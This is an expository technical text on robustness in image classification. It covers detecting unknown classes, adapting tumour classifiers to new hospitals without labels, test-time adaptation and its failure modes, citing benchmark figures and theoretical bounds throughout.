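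OpenMax, from Boult's team, uses a picture's distance from the known classes to estimate the probability that it belongs to none of them. For each class, it measures how far the training examples lie from the class average and fits a distribution to the largest distances using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to estimate how often rare floods occur. If a new picture lies improbably far from the "badger" average, OpenMax lowers the badger output and moves the difference to an additional output, "unknown". It then applies the softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together.

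Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Engineers collect sample outliers, pictures that show none of the known classes, and train the network to be as unsure as possible about them. Li and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\,\ell(f(x'),y_u),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $\alpha$ is the weight on the outliers and $y_u$ gives every class the same probability. With twenty species, the network should assign 5% to each when it sees an umbrella.

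### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

Papers on unknown detection often reported large gains over maximum softmax probability. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested how much of that gain ordinary training could match. They split each dataset's classes in five different ways, each time training networks on some classes and treating the rest as unknowns. For example, they trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and on 20 of the 200 in TinyImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet. They compared maximum softmax probability with two versions of ARPL, a leading method that learns for each class a point representing everything the class is not.

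Closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this correlation may come from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same data for every network. Vaze and colleagues took networks trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes, one easy and one hard. Across different network designs, the correlation was 0.63 for the easy set and 0.88 for the hard one. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

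Their explanation is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right about 70% of the pictures it labels with 70% confidence. The standard loss would produce this with unlimited training data, so a more accurate network should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a more reliable warning. This is plausible, but it covers only known classes. A network that is perfectly calibrated on foxes and badgers could still be confident when it misclassifies a raccoon dog, which it never saw in training.

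Vaze and colleagues then improved the simple baseline with longer training, more varied image distortions and other standard techniques, and replaced softmax probabilities with maximum logits. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, as earlier work reported it | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Maximum softmax probability, better training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
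| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| Stronger version of ARPL, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| Stronger version of ARPL, better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

On TinyImageNet, the baseline improved from not much better than chance to better than the specialised method, and nearly all of the gain came from training. When both were trained equally well, the average difference between ARPL and maximum logit over six benchmarks was 0.03 points. Many papers hadn't reported closed-set accuracy, so readers couldn't tell a better detector from a better-trained classifier.

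### Why they built a new benchmark

The old tests were small, and it was unclear which image features a detector had to use to pass them. In one, a network is trained to classify airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and then has to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. It might reject a bee because of the colours around it rather than because the bee belongs to a new class.

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to isolate new classes from such incidental differences. Three of its four parts cover bird species, car models and aircraft models respectively, so the classes within each part are variants of one thing. The bird pictures are labelled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, which the researchers used to calculate how closely each species resembles the others. They treated 100 species as known and sorted the other 100 into easy,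 medium and hard unknowns, where the hard ones are most like a known species. The fourth part uses ImageNet, whose classes form a tree of concepts, and measures similarity by the distance between classes in the tree.

On the birds, maximum logit reached an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy unknowns and 79.3% on the rest, with a closed-set accuracy of 86.2%. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 78.7% on the easy unknowns and 72.8% on the hard ones. ARPL did slightly better on ImageNet but worse on the birds. The unknown classes' similarity to the known ones affected AUROC far more than their variety did. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet classes lowered it by 5 to 6 points, whereas testing on 10,000 unknown classes instead of 1,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. The rangers should therefore be more concerned about one unknown species that resembles their animals, such as the raccoon dog, than about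 many that don't.

### Near and far unknowns

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5 and split the unknowns into near ones, which are hard to tell from known classes, and far ones, such as textures or digits. For the 1,000-class ImageNet, they based the split on how well detectors performed, so scores on near unknowns are lower there partly because of how the split was made. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the methods. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 known classes. ASH deletes most of the activity in a late layer of the network before computing a score.

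| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
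| OpenMax | 87.6 / 89.6 | 80.3 / 90.2 | 74.8 / 89.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

No method is best on every test. ASH is the best of these on the full ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure is best on near unknowns in both tests that included it, but Zhang and colleagues found that it helps mainly when the sample outliers resemble the unknowns in the test. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that outlier exposure performed poorly at larger scale, while scores sensitive to the magnitude of the features remained promising.

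The methods also differ in how much they reduce closed-set accuracy. The first seven in the table leave the classifier unchanged, so they don't reduce accuracy until someone sets a threshold and the system starts rejecting inputs from known classes. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200. Most other methods that alter training also lowered it by less than a point, but UDG cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 to 68.1%.

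The best combination on the full ImageNet raised closed-set accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training picture, and then applied ASH. The AUROC was 82.2% on near unknowns and 96.1% on far ones. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, was also better at classification and every kind of detection than a comparable network trained only on ImageNet. But higher accuracy doesn't ensure better detection. Two transformer networks, a newer design, were about 5 points more accurate than the standard ResNet and no better at detecting unknowns, perhaps because researchers had developed most of the scores on networks like ResNet.

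These rankings date from 2023, so they can't show which detector leads in 2026. The 2025 tests by Li and colleagues don't show a general winner either. Methods that combine features and logits did not consistently beat Mahalanobis distance or maximum softmax probability, and the simplest scores were still competitive. For a large classifier, the evidence favours working on a well-pretrained network first, then choosing among the scores that take little compute by testing them on the kind of unknowns expected in practice.

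### Rejecting unknowns while accepting the foggy badger

All the figures in the table come from tests in which the pictures of known classes look like the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test adds distorted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes. In that test, the AUROC of most methods on near unknowns fell by more than 10 points. For maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

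*ImageNet-OOD* provides a cleaner test of what detectors react to. It contains 31,807 pictures from 637 new classes, all selected from the larger collection that ImageNet came from, so that little besides the class would differ. The paper compares these with drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, matched by distance from the nearest ImageNet picture as measured by a separate network. At equal distance, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to a known class in a new style than to a new class. On the new classes, they barely improved on maximum softmax probability. In one example, enlarging a picture of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the picture more than 38% down the familiarity rankings of two detectors.

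The same paper explains that some of the newer methods' gains came from accepting more pictures of known classes that the classifier mislabels. A test of new-class detection rewards this because the pictures do show known classes. It would be a problem for a ranger, though, because those pictures would then enter the log under the wrong names.

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy under covariate shift, a drop that the ordinary accuracy test hardly shows. When Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the sample outliers from OpenOOD, its accuracy under covariate shift was more than 10% lower than that of a normally trained network. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures may well become unsure about familiar classes in unusual conditions, such as a badger in fog.

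The conflict is less severe for some methods. AugMix again improved both the detection of unknowns and accuracy on known pictures. Combined with SHE, a score that compares a picture's features with a stored pattern for each class, it raised the AUROC on near unknowns from 61.2% to 69.7% in the full-spectrum test. Accuracy on the known pictures in that test rose from 54.4% to 57.5%. Training on varied versions of known animals seems a safer way to improve a detector than training on things to reject, at least where fog is common.

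### When detection can't be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied what any algorithm could achieve from known examples alone. They call detection learnable if the error approaches that of the best available rule as training examples accumulate. This must hold for every pairing of known and unknown inputs under consideration, and for any share of unknowns.

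Overlap makes this impossible. Suppose that a tenth of the pictures of known animals are so blurred that they could equally show an unknown one, and that a tenth of the unknown pictures look exactly the same. If unknowns are rare, the system should accept blurred pictures, and if they are common, it should reject them. The training pictures are identical in both cases, so no number of them can reveal which rule is right. Fang and colleagues express the requirement as

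$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{in}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{out}(h).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of unknowns, $R^{in}$ and $R^{out}$ are the error rates on known and unknown inputs, $R^{\alpha}$ is their weighted average, and $\inf$ means the lowest value any available rule $h$ can reach. The condition requires a single rule to do as well as two specialists, one for each kind of input. In the blurred case, with $\alpha$ at one half, a rule that accepts every picture and names the animals correctly makes no mistakes on known animals, and a rule that rejects every picture makes none on unknown animals, so the right side is 0. Any single rule gets at least 5% of all pictures wrong, so the left side is at least 0.05.

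A second theorem shows that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable over the full set of separate pairings if three conditions hold. First, the set of rules must have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Second, for any given input, some rule must reject it. Third, there must be no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Detection is unlearnable in these cases because unknowns may lie in any gap between the training examples, however narrow.

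*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a wide enough gap between known and unknown inputs changes the result. If every unknown lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every known input, a system can accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown, and it wrongly rejects fewer known inputs as training examples accumulate. A fixed number of examples is enough for a given accuracy only if the known inputs also fit within a bounded region.

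This may explain why detectors do well on far unknowns. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style, but that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. But the rangers can't assume a gap for raccoon dogs, and even if one exists between the animals, the network's features have to preserve it.

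### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors fail for a more basic reason than a poor choice of score, which is that they don't measure whether a picture shows an unknown class. A distance score measures whether the picture's features are far from those seen in training, and a logit score measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. A picture of a fox and a badger may leave the network unsure even though both classes are known, while a raccoon dog, which is unknown, may get a confident answer if it has enough of a badger's features.

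Both kinds of error appear in their tests. Some ImageNet pictures contain objects from several known classes, and logit scores separated these poorly from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. For a class of striped textures, the networks were as confident as on known pictures, and detection was close to chance. When the logit threshold was set to accept 95% of known pictures, more than 60% of unknown ones were also accepted, on average across 14 networks.

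The researchers estimated how much a better score could help by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown pictures, which no real detector can do in advance. Even this "oracle" made errors, because some unknown pictures had features indistinguishable from those of known ones. With the largest version of DINOv2, the error was still above 5%. A more flexible oracle might do somewhat better, but the result suggests a limit to how much a new formula for the last layer can help. Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average when the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space. But choosing them required the unknown pictures, and directions that helped detect one kind of unknown made detection of others worse.

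Modelling the known data more accurately doesn't necessarily help either. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, known values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unknown ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact distribution of the known values rejects those far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. One that rejects only the highest values reaches 0.92, even though it corresponds to a very inaccurate model of the known data. It does better because unknown values tend to be higher than known ones, which a detector can't learn from the known data alone.

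The argument is strongest for near unknowns, and it holds for the raccoon dog. It is weaker for far unknowns, which look nothing like the training pictures, because unusual features or low confidence are then good evidence that an image doesn't belong. ASH's 95.7% on far unknowns is therefore hard to dismiss as an answer to the wrong question.

Adding a class for "anything else" trains a network directly to reject unfamiliar inputs, but it needs representative examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The rangers could therefore use such a class for umbrellas, sheep and passing walkers, all of which they can photograph in advance. For animals the rangers haven't thought of, Li and colleagues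 consider pretraining on many classes useful, because a network that has learned to separate many similar animals is more likely to have features that distinguish a raccoon dog from a badger.

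## Tumour detection in a new hospital: adapting without labels

A classifier trained to detect tumours in one hospital's tissue slides may be less accurate at another hospital. Laboratories dye tissue before scanning it, and their dyes and scanners differ, so the same kind of tumour may look pink at one hospital and purple at another. Labelling slides takes a pathologist's time, but every hospital accumulates unlabelled slides in its ordinary work. Several methods try to adapt the classifier to a new hospital using only the unlabelled slides.

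### Five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets, each with a real shift, such as new cameras, countries or hospitals. One of them is Camelyon17, the tissue collection on which equally accurate models differed by up to 45 points. It holds about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. This is true of half the patches in each part of the dataset, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

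| Part of the dataset | Hospitals | Patches | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | first three | 302,436 | |
| Check on familiar hospitals | first three, same slides | 33,560 | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Validation | fourth | 34,904 | 84.9% (3.1) |
| Test | fifth | 85,054 | 70.3% (6.4) |

Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. The 93.2% is probably a little too high, since those patches come from the same slides as the training patches. But harder tissue doesn't explain the 23-point drop. When the team moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

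The figures in brackets are standard deviations over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. Some runs did well at the fifth hospital, but their scores at the other four didn't reliably predict which ones would. A comparison between two methods therefore means little unless each method has several training runs.

The team also tried three methods that use each training patch's hospital of origin to look for features that work at all the training hospitals. These methods averaged between 59.5% and 68.4% at the fifth hospital, no better than ordinary training. None of them trained on patches from the fifth hospital.

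### A limit on the error at a new hospital

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how wrong a classifier can be when it moves from one source of data to another. Let $h$ be a rule that labels every input 0 or 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}.$$

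The left side is the rule's error at the new hospital, the target. The right side has four terms.

- **Source error**, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the rule's error at the hospital that supplied the labels.
- **Distance between domains**, $\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, concerns pairs of rules that the classifier could have learned. For each pair, one measures how often the two rules disagree at each hospital. The distance is twice the largest difference between the two rates. If two rules always agree at the old hospital but disagree on 30% of patches at the new one, half the distance is at least 0.3. Estimating it takes only unlabelled patches.
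- **Best joint error**, $\lambda$, is the lowest total that any single rule can reach when one adds its errors at the two hospitals. Nobody can measure it without labels from the new hospital.
- **Sampling error**, the last term, shrinks as the number of unlabelled patches from each hospital, $m'$, grows. It increases with $d$, the VC dimension of the set of rules.

If the source error is 5%, half the distance is 10%, the best joint error is 4% and the sampling error is negligible, the error at the new hospital is at most 19%. For real networks, the sampling error isn't negligible. With 600,000 unlabelled patches from each hospital and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term is about 0.09 when $d$ is 10, but far above 1 when $d$ is a million. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. It still shows which quantities have to be small for adaptation to work.

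### Making the hospitals indistinguishable

Ordinary training reduces only the source error. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method, known as DANN, for reducing the distance as well. "Adversarial" here refers to training two parts of a network against each other, not to tampered inputs.

1. The lower layers turn labelled patches from the old hospitals and unlabelled patches from the new one into features.
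2. A label predictor uses the features of the labelled patches to decide between tumour and normal tissue.
3. A domain classifier uses the features of all the patches to guess whether each came from an old hospital or the new one.
4. Training improves both of these parts, but changes the lower layers so as to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier.

The fourth step reverses a gradient, which tells training how to change each weight to reduce an error. DANN adds a layer that passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by a negative number on its way back. If raising a weight in the layers below would make the hospitals easier to tell apart, the reversed gradient pushes that weight down.

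The domain classifier's error rate $\epsilon$ also gives a rough estimate of distance, $2(1-2\epsilon)$. The estimate is 2 if the classifier always identifies the hospital correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

### When alignment does harm

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which perfect alignment leads to failure on a solvable problem. This version of it uses invented hospital measurements. Each patch has only one feature, its darkness. At hospital A, darkness is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and patches above 5 are tumour. Hospital B uses a different dye, so darkness runs from 20 to 30, and patches below 25 are tumour. The rule "tumour if between 5 and 25" classifies every patch correctly at both hospitals.

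Now suppose an alignment method subtracts 20 from every value at B. The two hospitals' values become indistinguishable, but a patch with a darkness of 8 is tumour at A and normal at B. Every other value also has opposite labels at the two hospitals, so any rule's error rates at A and B add up to 100%. The rule "tumour if above 5" has an error rate of 0% at A and therefore 100% at B. Without the alignment, it would have been wrong on only half of B's patches.

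The bound accounts for this. If the classifier can learn any rule that calls a single range of values tumour, and sampling error is negligible, the terms are:

| | Source error | Half the distance | Best joint error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Alignment removed the distance but raised the best joint error by the same amount, so a team that tracked only the first two terms would wrongly conclude that alignment had fully succeeded.

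A second problem arises when the share of tumour patches differs between hospitals, and Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose half the patches at A are tumour but only a tenth at B. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only those features must label the same share of patches as tumour at both. If it labels 50% as tumour, it is wrong on at least 40% of B's patches, and if it labels 10%, it is wrong on at least 40% of A's. For any share in between, the two error rates still add up to at least 40 percentage points. Camelyon17's test patches don't pose this problem because the benchmark balances the two classes, but the slides that reach a hospital laboratory aren't balanced.

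Unlabelled data can't always reveal such failures. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that when the inputs from two sources don't overlap, the same observations are consistent with both the best and the worst possible error at the target. A problem similar to the darkness example has also occurred with real slides. *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction* (2026) compared ways of removing the differences in appearance between two hospitals. One method, StainFuser, brought the hospitals' patches closer together but made tumour and normal tissue harder to tell apart. The paper's own method kept the two classes distinct, so alignment doesn't have to make them harder to separate.

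### What 600,000 unlabelled patches gained

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. For Camelyon17, it added 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital and others from the remaining four hospitals. In the experiments below, the methods that use unlabelled data used patches from the test hospital. The numbers in brackets are again standard deviations between runs.

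| Method | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered patches | 85.8% | 70.8% (7.2) |
| Ordinary training, distorted patches | 90.6% | 82.0% (7.4) |
| CORAL | 90.4% | 77.9% (6.6) |
| DANN | 86.9% | 68.4% (9.2) |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3% | 67.7% (8.2) |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% (4.9) |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% (1.7) |
| SwAV | 92.3% | 91.4% (2.0) |

Randomly distorting the training patches, including their colours, raised accuracy at the new hospital by 11 points without using any unlabelled data, presumably because it imitates differences in dye. All six methods further down the table also used distorted patches, so they should be compared with the 82.0% achieved by distortion alone. Four of them score lower than that, including DANN and CORAL (which matches the averages and correlations of features from different hospitals).

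The other four methods either train on the classifier's own predictions or learn features without any labels. Pseudo-Label treats the current predictions on new patches as correct and trains on them, updating them with every batch. FixMatch also updates them with every batch, but trains the network to make the same prediction on a heavily distorted version of the patch. Noisy Student first finishes training one network, the teacher, then uses its labels for the new patches to train a second network. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly changing the predictions might do harm, which would explain why Noisy Student did so much better.

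SwAV first trains a network, without labels, to assign different distorted versions of the same patch to the same cluster. It then trains the network on the labelled patches. This almost closed the gap between hospitals and made the runs differ far less from one another.

The success hardly carried over to the other datasets. Noisy Student and SwAV also helped with satellite pictures from later years, but on the remaining datasets most methods did not beat ordinary training. On the wildlife cameras of iWildCam, ordinary training scored 32.2 on a measure that gives every species equal weight, Noisy Student 32.1 and SwAV 29.0. The unlabelled pictures came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them at the test sites. A model trained with the true labels of these pictures scored 44.0, so they contained useful information.

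These methods also relied on labels for tuning. Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings using labelled data from the fourth hospital, which was kept separate for validation. A hospital without such labels would have to guess the settings, which the team found can greatly affect accuracy after a shift.

### Adapting as the slides arrive

DANN and SwAV require the original training data and a new round of training. A hospital that buys a finished classifier may have neither the data nor the computers to retrain it. Test-time adaptation needs only the classifier and the new inputs.

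The simplest version re-estimates normalisation statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each internal measurement, or channel, on a common scale. A layer subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ learned in training:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. Suppose they are 100 and 20 for one channel. Then a patch with the value 130 becomes 1.5 before the scale and shift. A darker dye at the new hospital adds 40 to every value, so the same tissue now gives 170, which becomes 3.5. If the layer instead uses the mean of the new patches, 140, the result is 1.5 again. To adapt the network, we run a batch of new patches through it and replace the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in each layer in turn with those of the batch.

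Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a second step, which also changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The aim is to make the network's predictions more confident, which means lowering their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0.67 for a 60/40 prediction and 0.33 for a 90/10 prediction. For each batch, Tent computes fresh normalisation statistics and makes its predictions. It then calculates how each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ affects the average entropy of those predictions, and adjusts these parameters slightly to reduce it. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch. The other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed, which limits how far the network can change from its trained state.

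The rationale is that confident predictions are more often right, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, fresh statistics alone gave an error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced this to 44.0%. The best earlier result from robust training without extra pictures was 50.2%. Tent also cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% for a model trained on street-view digits and tested on MNIST's handwritten digits, the same two collections as in Hoffman's example.

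Tent failed in the opposite direction, raising the error of an MNIST-trained model on street-view digits from 71.3% to 79.8%. Confidence is a poor guide when most of the model's initial predictions are wrong. DIRT-T, which also trains on the original labelled data, reduced the error to 45.5%.

### Collapse

A network can minimise entropy by giving the same confident answer to everything. If half the patches in a test contain tumour, a network that calls every patch normal with 99.9% confidence has an entropy of 0.008 and an accuracy of 50%. By entropy alone, it scores better than a network that is 90% sure of each answer and right 90% of the time.

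A small calculation shows how adaptation can drift towards this. Let $z$ be the network's score for tumour, so that the probability of tumour is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

Reducing entropy therefore raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, whether or not they are right. Suppose a batch has three uncertain patches with scores of 1, 1 and −1, and adaptation can change only a shift added to all three scores. Raising the shift reduces entropy for two patches and increases it for the third, with equal strength for each, so the shift goes up. Once it has risen by more than 1, the third patch is also classified as tumour, and raising the shift further reduces entropy for all three. Tent adjusts many shifts and scales across a whole batch, which makes this outcome harder to reach, but a long run of one-sided batches can have a similar effect.

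*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, likewise warns that errors can accumulate when a model minimises entropy, and it describes several remedies. EATA skips inputs with high entropy. The three patches above each have an entropy of 0.58, so a limit of 0.4 would exclude them all, but the network could still learn from its confident mistakes. AETTA estimates accuracy without labels by checking how often predictions change when random parts of the network are switched off, which could alert an operator before a collapse goes far. SAR, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes, looks for weights where small changes have little effect on entropy, so a bad update should do less damage.

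Operators can also limit how far the model drifts. They can restore its original weights at intervals, but the model then loses anything useful it has learned. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) takes a gentler approach and ties the changing model to the original one.

### Unbalanced batches

Fresh statistics depend on the mix of tissue in the batch. Suppose a channel responds to crowded cell nuclei, with a value of 130 for tumour and 70 for normal tissue. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 30, so tumour becomes +1 and normal tissue −1. In a batch that contains only tumour, the mean is about 130, so every patch ends up near 0 and the layer has removed the difference that the classifier uses. This could easily happen in a laboratory that processes slides one at a time, because neighbouring patches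 tend to show the same tissue.

The problem is severe with a single image. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) tested several methods for outlining breast tumours in scans. Tent and another method did worse because they took statistics from the test image, and the paper recommends keeping the statistics from training. A classifier can also adapt from a store of earlier inputs, as STAMP does, which reduces the influence of any one unusual slide. The store helps only if it contains a reasonable mix, and without labels the system has to estimate the mix from its own predictions.

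### Unknown classes in the stream

So far, every input has belonged to a known class. If a raccoon dog walks past the wildlife camera, the classifier may call it a badger with 55% confidence, low enough for a detector to reject it. Tent adjusts the network to give more confident answers on pictures like this one, which might raise the confidence in "badger" to 80%. Adaptation has then removed the low confidence that the detector relied on to reject unknown inputs.

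Feature alignment has the same weakness. DANN is designed to make the features of new pictures indistinguishable from those of old ones. If raccoon dogs appear only among the new pictures, it can succeed only by giving them the features of some known species. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of methods for locating objects in pictures, warn that alignment that ignores categories can do harm when the mix of categories changes. Open-set methods are designed to identify the categories that both sources share and align only those.

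AUTO raises the entropy of predictions on inputs it takes to be unknown, the reverse of what Tent does. But it has to identify those inputs first, and the near unknowns that detectors miss are the ones most likely to be mistaken for badgers. EATA's limit has a similar weakness, since it skips uncertain inputs but still adapts to unknown ones that get a confident answer. A system that needs to both adapt and reject unknown inputs should therefore decide whether to reject a picture before adapting to it, preferably using a score from the unadapted network. This works better for the raccoon dog than for the foggy badger, which the unadapted network may reject because it looks strange.

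### Malicious inputs

An ordinary classifier handles each input separately. With test-time adaptation, the inputs in a batch share their statistics, and each batch can alter the weights used for the next. Someone who can submit inputs to a shared system may therefore influence its answers on other people's inputs without changing those inputs. The usual measures of adversarial insensitivity don't cover this, because they test only changes to the input being labelled.

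One defence is to use statistics that a few extreme values can't move far. The mean of 98, 100, 100, 102 and 600 is 200, but the median is 100. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) cites MedBN, a method designed for malicious test samples. Operators can also restrict who contributes to a batch, or stop adapting when the statistics change suddenly. Both precautions reduce the flexibility that makes adaptation attractive.

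### What the newer tests measure

Many published gains were measured under easier conditions than a hospital's. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, criticises the field's reliance on artificial corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C. It also notes that most evaluations include tens of shifts at most, whereas a system in long use might meet hundreds or thousands. A method could therefore pass these tests but collapse after a year in use.

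The choice of method also depends on how quickly predictions are needed. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates how useful nine methods are under time pressure. In its set-up, ordinary prediction on a batch of 64 pictures took about 38.7 milliseconds. Six of the methods, including Tent, must also compute gradients. This extra computation may make them unsuitable for a live video feed but would hardly matter for slides that wait overnight. The evaluation resets every method between types of corruption, so it doesn't test for collapse over long streams.

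*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses tissue images with real differences between hospitals. It trains models with five network designs, including one pretrained on a large collection of tissue images, on an earlier set of lymph-node patches. It then adapts them separately to each of Camelyon17's five hospitals and examines whether the explanations for a model's answers remain stable.

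Such pretrained models may reduce the need for adaptation. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested four of them with and without training slides from the test hospitals. The results are AUROC percentages for distinguishing tissue types.

| Pretrained model | Camelyon16, familiar / new hospitals | Lung cancer, familiar / new hospitals |
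|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 99.4 / 99.3 | 89.7 / 85.5 |
| UNI2-h | 99.2 / 98.9 | 88.8 / 83.6 |
| hibou-L | 99.0 / 98.5 | 90.7 / 84.1 |
| H-optimus-1 | 99.4 / 99.1 | 91.1 / 88.1 |

Moving to a new hospital lowered the four other methods' scores by at most half a point on Camelyon16, an older dataset related to Camelyon17, but by 3 to 7 points on lung cancer. The paper's own method lost nothing on either. Its score of 89.1 at new hospitals was the best for lung cancer, but on Camelyon16 it scored below all four. Good results on the best-known test set therefore don't show that the problem is solved.

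Colour still matters for these models. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), their average accuracy on bowel tissue was 94.0% when the images had standardised colours and 86.9% when they didn't. Averaging the predictions over rotated and flipped copies of each image recovered only 0.3 points.

A hospital would do well to start with a pretrained model and standardised colours, then have a pathologist label some patches from its own slides. Those labels would show whether adaptation is necessary, and they could also be used for training. In the WILDS experiment, adding even one labelled slide to the training data raised accuracy by 12 points. If the model still performs worse on the hospital's slides, adapting it once on stored slides and testing it before use is safer than letting it change with every batch, which the rules for approved medical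 software may not allow.

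## Fine-tuning an image-text model on few labels

Adaptation without labels can't add a new class such as the pine marten, for which the rangers may have only a handful of pictures. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) treats learning from so few examples as a matter of robustness, because most recognition methods assume a large, cleanly labelled training set. The usual solution today is to fine-tune a pretrained model, but fine-tuning on clear pictures can make the model less accurate on foggy ones.

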